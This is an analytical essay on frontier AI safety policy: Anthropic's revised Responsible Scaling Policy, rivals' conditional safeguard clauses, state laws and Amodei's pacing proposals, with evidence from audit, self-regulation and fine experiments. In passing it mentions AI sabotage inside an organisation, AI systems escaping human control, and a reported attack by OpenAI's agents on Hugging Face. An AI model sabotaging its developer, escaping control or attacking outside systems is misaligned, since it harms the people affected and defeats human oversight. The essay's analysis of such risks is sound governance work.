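Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. If Anthropic could not put the next set in place before a model reached the matching ability, it would pause training and release. The company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

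Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it hoped its staff would hurry to finish the safeguards because launches depended on them, and that other companies would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It left the safeguards above the third level largely undefined because they were hard to specify for models still several generations away. It also expected that some of them would probably be beyond any single company. It hoped that by the time it needed them, governments would have recognised the danger and would help. The promise was unilateral as written, but keeping it at the higher levels depended on an ideal assumption about governments.

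A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy contained an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar, allowing Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. METR, which helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023, had suggested that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

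Some smaller revisions also made the policy easier to keep. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it began applying the third level to its models and narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. Outsiders can assess this reason, whereas xAI gave none when it removed thresholds that its new model had just exceeded. After Anthropic's change, however, meeting the standard no longer showed that a model was protected against theft by sophisticated employees.

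### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

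Anthropic's policy now has two lists of safeguards. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow that list alone.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
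| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded teams, who might steal the model |
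| Carry out sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors it | Argue convincingly that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, and publish reports for outside review | Argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor the company's own chief executive could use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

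For the second and fourth rows, Anthropic expects the industry to need roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, a level meant to stop states from stealing model weights. So a rule like "stop training if you cannot keep a foreign intelligence service out" belongs in the right-hand column. Anthropic recommends something close to this rule for everybody but no longer promises to follow it alone.

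To support the middle column, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals are no safer, it has to use the report to compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission.

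In the two-developer calculation, a developer's own estimates decide the answer, and these rules address that weakness. Under version 3, more people see the estimates and some of them can refuse. But Anthropic still produces the estimates. The policy requires an outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

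### Three scenarios about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic promises to do in three situations that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the last row of the table. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

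- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their safeguards as far as it can judge them, and delay until it does.
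- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

The promise that applies when a company is in the lead covers the situation in which pausing alone helps. A developer with a long lead can pause without losing much of its chance of finishing first, so almost any improvement in its own safety lowers the total risk. The promise that depends on competitors being careful removes the reason to fear being overtaken. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

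The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals' safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it. The new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. Companies seldom know much about their rivals' internal safeguards, and the new wording lets Anthropic stay at the lower level when it doesn't know, whereas the old wording kept the strict rule in place. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

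A promise to match careful competitors also has a weakness if everybody makes it. Suppose three developers adopt the same clause and all start with mediocre safeguards. None of them has strong evidence that the other two are careful, so all three can keep their promise without improving. They will improve only if one of them moves first or an outsider verifies that they are moving together. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has modest hopes for the appendix and regards it mainly as a statement of intent.

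The definition of "highly capable" began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on what it expected from future models. The day before the disclosure, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, neither promise to delay seems to apply. Amodei wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), and nobody has strong evidence that all of them are careful.

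Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model anyway, from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on later models for 14 days, except on safety. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, but the company had not promised to do so. Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so an adviser cannot count on Anthropic repeating them.

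### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025. One of his arguments is that the old policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have had to protect the model against states, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself but does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of it.

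The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Once crossing the threshold for automated research no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared it crossed, based on a forecast. But the incentive has not disappeared. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up in AI progress at less than the factor of two that defines the threshold. According to Zinner, METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the speed-up was 1.97. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. A week before that date, Anthropic had revised the definition to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows, giving the technical reason that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. In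 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the company's conclusion that the stronger model has not crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's conduct counts against the argument, because it shows that a strict threshold doesn't always stop a company from declaring that it has crossed it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that Astra might have crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, one day after the company reached that conclusion, even though its own rules made the conclusion burdensome. Astra's hacking results may have been unusually clear, though, and thresholds for biology or automated research may leave much more room for a convenient judgement.

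Karnofsky also argues that a lone slowdown might achieve little, because a company can be unable to show that a model is safe and still be far from able to show that it is dangerous. The main example is Anthropic's experience with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrived before the trial finished. A company that paused at that point would be asking governments to act on evidence that had not convinced the company. Karnofsky expects that it would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a company near the front of the field is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down.

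Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, which implies that all the developers would gain if all held back. Karnofsky doubts that today's race fits that description, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If Anthropic is right, conditional promises could work once the companies can check on one another. But if Karnofsky is right, at least one company would race whatever the others promised, and only a constraint imposed against its will would help. In that case the policy's appendix would be of little use, which may be why Karnofsky expects little from it.

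Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and both arguments excuse it from its most expensive promise, so their steps should be checked. One looks weak. Anthropic claims that a developer that fell behind could no longer do safety research. Yet in September 2026 its chief executive described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A company that stopped training larger models could keep studying the ones it had. It would lose revenue, staff and influence, which might matter as much, but those losses are commercial as well as losses to safety.

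Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. That prediction has roughly held so far. OpenAI paused some work on Astra under its own framework and paused some advanced training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic delayed one training run. These pauses mostly lasted weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but a pause required by the old policy might have lasted years.

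### GovAI's doubts, and its change of mind

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A report that concludes the risk is too high but justifies going ahead will not cause the same alarm. Anthropic had also let people believe that the old promise was binding, so people who now find out about the escape clause have less reason to believe the new commitments.

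Williams and Freund also worried about other companies, because many based their frameworks on Anthropic's. Those companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding risk reports or roadmaps. Even in these new documents, Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to leave out. A company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, campaign hard for rules that bind everybody, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was not doing enough of this. They suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before the release of models above a certain capability level.

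Two considerations changed their overall view. They came to value the new reports and roadmap, which cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way. They also compared the choices Anthropic would have had on reaching a threshold it could not meet:

1. It could pause, fall behind and, in its own view, lose the ability to do safety research.
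2. It could use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small, even if it was not.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

They prefer the last of these, partly because they never thought Anthropic would really pause. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a commitment in place that nobody will follow.

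The list leaves out a promise to pause for a limited time. Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks, which suggests it could have promised a delay of about that length in February. Such a promise would have been much weaker than the old one but much easier to believe, and it would have kept some of the alarm that Williams and Freund value.

In April, Anthropic reported completing two goals on its roadmap, including the launch of some ambitious security research projects. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed a harder goal in October by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system was intended to do at least as well as the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme. Anthropic had set a target date of 1 January 2027 and had been only moderately confident of meeting it. This supports Karnofsky's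 view that people work harder towards goals that are difficult but achievable. It also illustrates the complaint about self-reporting, since Anthropic designed the system, the comparison and the goal.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report from the week of the policy change, attributed the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly.

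By contrast, Google DeepMind described some safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | Starting point | What a careless rival changes |
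|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strict safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards and has to press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards recommended for everyone | Google DeepMind may not adopt them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strict safeguards | OpenAI may lower them, publicly, and has to stay above the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its own plan, plus stricter recommendations for all | Anthropic keeps to its own plan |

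OpenAI and Google DeepMind had qualified their promises long before Anthropic's rewrite, so they weren't copying it. If they followed any example, it was probably Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024, but all three companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same wording separately.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival restricts it little if that rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then give up most of its own and still comply. The condition about overall risk restricts OpenAI more, but how much depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will go to the system with the weakest safeguards, so once one developer offers such help freely, a second adds little risk. In contrast, each additional AI system that might escape human control adds to the danger. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse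 for relaxing a filter on biology questions than for relaxing the monitoring of a company's own agents. OpenAI's clause does not draw this distinction, and an adviser could reasonably ask for it.

### Do laws lead developers to promise less?

California's SB 53 holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same. Suppose one company promises to pause if its security falls short, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both fall short and carry on, only the first has broken its promise, so only the first risks a penalty. A company's lawyers would see this before publication and recommend the vaguer wording.

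The developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers its statutory duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation and which includes practices that go beyond the law. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began with internal use.

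So the law has probably led companies to divide their promises, keeping the ambitious ones out of the document written for regulators. It is harder to show that the law has led them to promise less in total. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had started pushing for the change in early 2025, before the California legislature passed the law. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky cited penalties as a reason. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses are also older than the law. Competition explains the weakening at least as well as the law does.

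Legislators could remove most of the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum themselves, since a company couldn't lower its obligations below it. The EU's code of practice goes some way towards this by describing what a framework should contain. Companies may still hesitate to promise more than the minimum, and protecting those that miss a voluntary target and report it promptly would help with that. But legislators or regulators would have to know what the minimum should be, a problem SB 53 avoided by letting each developer write its own framework.

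### Asking government to bind everyone

If a developer won't hold back alone, it can ask for a rule that also holds back its rivals. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies did something like this on 28 July 2026, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was mainly for capacity, since no government can enforce a limit on the pace of development if it can't measure that pace. The employees signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit their companies to anything.

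Amodei took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. Calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, he argued, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI by studying them. By 2026 an extra year or two would be valuable. His plan distinguished what a company can do alone from what it cannot:

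1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult, so this needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

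The order has a logic that Anthropic's appendix lacked. A promise that depends on competitors being careful is useless until someone can tell whether they are, and evaluators inside every company could provide that evidence. According to Axios, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the September call.

On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposed principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. As Diario TI describes the proposal, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators. A model much more capable than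 its predecessors could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except on safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set ability thresholds beyond which companies could not train or release a model without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei argues for compulsion because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, which is why nobody leaves aircraft or medicines to voluntary rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy had already implied as much. His proposal would turn part of the industry-wide column into law, and Anthropic could then follow it without fearing that American rivals would overtake. Williams and Freund had asked for this kind of advocacy in the spring. Calvin's criticism shows why some people still doubt Anthropic's advocacy. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant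 parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei answered Calvin in October by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In November he wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

Amodei also still believes in voluntary example, through a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. This can work for practices that candidates notice and like, but a candidate is unlikely to turn down a job over the security of model weights. Amodei doesn't claim that example alone is enough. He acknowledges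 that the strategy works better for a leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because the standard at the "top" is still far too low and a company can set an example from second place.

### Replies to Amodei's proposal

Several critics thought the proposal too weak. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. An American law can't provide such a long slowdown, because Chinese developers would go on working. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that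 the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long safety research needs, which nobody knows, and about whether China would respond to restraint or exploit it. The law Amodei proposes also assumes that American companies will obey a regulator and that export controls will keep China behind. Lifland's pause assumes that China's government will be willing to negotiate, though the plan includes a fallback in case it isn't.

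David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which Axios reported in December, came from the other side. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the charge more specific, arguing that rules designed for companies with armies of lawyers let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on the officials who could switch it off. This second objection is fair, because an agency able to block training runs could use that power for other ends, as the Pentagon arguably did with its own powers when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

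The charge about newcomers is weaker, because the proposed law would exempt smaller companies such as Argil until they reached the frontier. Established companies that want to keep competitors out usually prefer rules that everyone has to pay for. Among frontier companies, the effect depends on who is ahead. If they are only a few months apart, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of the leader's advantage, so a company that feared falling behind would have more commercial reason to propose it than one that was sure of its lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei's motives could also be what he says they are. According to Diario TI, the essay gives no values for the ability thresholds, so nobody can yet work out which company the law would stop first.

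## Should rules be written as if every developer were self-interested?

Amodei's proposed law would restrict Anthropic in the same way whether he wanted to protect the public or Anthropic's position. An old argument holds that all rules should work regardless of motive. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who acts only from private interest, and should make that interest lead him to serve the public.

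Hume thought the maxim that everyone should be supposed a knave was "true in politics" but "false in fact", which he found strange. He defended it because a constitution that does not control selfish rulers leaves the public with only their goodwill to rely on, which he considered no security at all. He also argued that people behave worse in groups than alone. Someone who advances a party's interest can count on the party's approval and soon learns to ignore its opponents, and because the majority decides, a few public-spirited members make no difference. A company deciding whether to release a model is a group of this kind. Colleagues will thank the manager who gets the model out on time, and may outvote the security engineer who objects.

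People who cite the maxim today often add a reason Hume did not give. A rule that restrains knaves will still work if the people it covers turn out to be honest, while a rule that relies on honesty fails if they are not. If so, the safe choice for an adviser who knows little about a developer is to assume self-interest. But this argument holds only if honest people keep behaving well under a rule written for knaves, and economists have found cases in which they do not.

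### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence for Hume's maxim comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit in which a private firm measures their emissions. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Under the rules, an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably took none.

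Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. The rest had to accept a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
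4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched those checks.

The researchers also had the same colleges check some plants under the old system, to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The table gives the results for suspended particles in boiler smoke.

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
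|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

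The new system made reports more accurate without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. Whatever these auditors' characters were, their reports depended on who hired them and whether anyone checked. This strongly supports Hume, with two limits. First, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed, and they expect the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee without checks, for example, would leave plants free to bribe the auditor. Second, the new system left some false reporting, as the last row of the table shows.

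### A voluntary programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried the opposite approach. After a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering areas including pollution and emergency planning. Every member had to take part, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled any.

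In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined what the programme achieved, using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that took part tended to be dirtier than their peers at the start. They then improved more slowly than companies outside the programme, although this difference was no longer statistically significant with controls for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had speeded up improvement among its members.

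Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, so a company could have pointed to its falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked. The comparison with non-members undermines that claim. The studies of AI companies' promises had no such comparison group.

King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined for the good name and then done little to earn it. Their data don't rule out that members simply reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse, or that the programme helped in ways that emissions do not capture, such as preventing accidents. But Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

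Self-regulation seems to have done better in American nuclear power. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to supervise, regulation had weakened competition between them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in. The institute twice disclosed its assessments to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, often by third parties.

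Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but they compete fiercely, as chemical firms did. The audits that six AI companies promised at the White House in September 2026 go further than the original Responsible Care, because outsiders would do some of the checking. But the agreement sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit and requires no agency to act on the result.

### Fines that made parents later

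The best-known evidence against Hume's maxim comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten centres where parents often collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres rose from about 8 a week to an average of about 16 while the fine applied, and did not fall when the centres dropped it after another twelve weeks. The four centres without a fine saw no noticeable change.

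Many readers take this as a case of motivational crowding out, in which an outside reward or penalty weakens people's own reasons for behaving well. On this account, parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting came to see lateness as a service they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini mainly explain the result by what parents learned from the fine. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that the worst that could happen was a bill for ten shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

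If the fine destroyed the parents' sense of duty, a legislator should hesitate to fine an AI developer that already feels responsible. If the parents had merely learned that the centres were lenient, fines can work as long as developers don't conclude that a small fine is the worst penalty they face. A frontier developer might treat New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation as a price, unless it expects a much worse penalty for a second.

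Fines had more success in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, which from January 2013 charged parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the fine, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child. Both explanations of the Haifa result are consistent with this one, since the town appealed to parents' consciences and also let them know that a harsher penalty could follow. Before the fine, lateness was also much rarer than in Haifa, at about five cases per centre per month, and comparing one year with the next cannot rule out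 other causes.

The Haifa result may be less general than its fame suggests. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people recruited online and asked how late they would expect to be. In their initial results, unlike in Haifa, fines reduced expected lateness, and people's moral view of lateness did not shift as the crowding-out story predicts. People's survey predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but an adviser should not rely heavily on a study of ten day-care centres.

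### The costs of control

Crowding out has more support from laboratory experiments. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008) reviewed 41 of them, most played anonymously for real money. Incentives weakened moral motives in most of the experiments and strengthened them in a few. Bowles found that economists' usual assumption, that an incentive simply adds to whatever moral motives people already have, commonly fails.

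An experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld comes closest to the relationship between a regulator and a company. One player, acting as an employee, chose how much to produce. Producing cost the employee money and benefited another player, the employer. Before the employee decided, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Employees produced less when employers imposed a minimum, and more than half of them then produced only the minimum. If employees were purely selfish, a minimum would always have raised the employer's earnings, because employees left free would have produced nothing. Instead, employers who imposed a low minimum earned on average half as much as those who imposed none, and those who imposed a medium one earned a third less. Most employees agreed afterwards that the minimum was a sign of distrust.

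The figures suggest that control does the most damage when it demands little, because a low minimum gains the employer almost nothing and still offends the employee. For the better developers, a law that only requires them to publish a document of their own design may be such a minimum. Other experimenters have since reproduced the harm from control, but found that it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties, which should encourage supporters of an industry-wide rule.

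The effect of threatening a penalty also depends on whether the demand seems fair. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one player sent money to another, named the amount wanted back, and could threaten a fine if the other returned less. The threat reduced the amount returned by 38% when the request would have given the sender most of the gains, but by only 8% when it would have split them equally. So a licensing agency may lose little goodwill by threatening to penalize developers for breaking a requirement they think reasonable, but it could lose a good deal if they believe the requirement exists to help a rival.

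Penalties can also support good faith. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan cooperated more when they knew that others who did not cooperate would be punished, even though their own incentives were unchanged. Bowles suggests that they wanted to cooperate but did not want to be exploited. A developer that would like to pause but fears that rivals would overtake it is in much the same position. A law that presumes bad faith may let that developer act in good faith without falling behind.

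A temporary law, however, could do lasting harm. In another of the experiments, an incentive greatly increased people's contributions to a shared fund, but when the same people later played without it, they gave 26% less than people who had never had it. If companies respond the same way, a safety rule that one administration introduces and the next repeals could leave developers less careful than if the rule had never existed. This is only a possibility, since the experiments lasted a few hours at most, but American AI policy has already changed direction once in this way.

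### From students to companies

The evidence on the two sides comes from different kinds of actor. Duflo and colleagues, like King and Lenox, studied companies with money at stake, whereas Bowles mostly reviewed experiments on individuals, many of them students. If Hume was right that honour restrains groups less than individuals, a company has less good faith for a rule to destroy. A large developer also has lawyers and accountants who work out what a penalty would cost and won't be offended by it.

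There is some evidence of crowding out in business, however. Graafland finds that government regulation directly improves companies' environmental performance but also weakens business leaders' own motivation to improve it, which cancels some of the gain. Only companies whose leaders already had little motivation avoided this loss. Frontier developers may be more exposed to this effect than most companies, since many of their staff care about safety enough to have signed the July letter on pacing AI. These staff might hold the same views after a strict law passed, but managers might start asking them what the law requires instead of what would be safe.

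This would matter less where a rule can fully describe good conduct. A company that keeps its plant under a numerical pollution limit has done what the public wanted, whatever its motives. Nobody can yet set a comparable limit for most of the dangers of frontier AI. A developer acting in good faith looks for dangers that no rule mentions, while one that only wants to comply runs the required tests and stops. Bowles makes the same point about employment, where no contract can specify that someone will work hard and well, so employers depend on goodwill.

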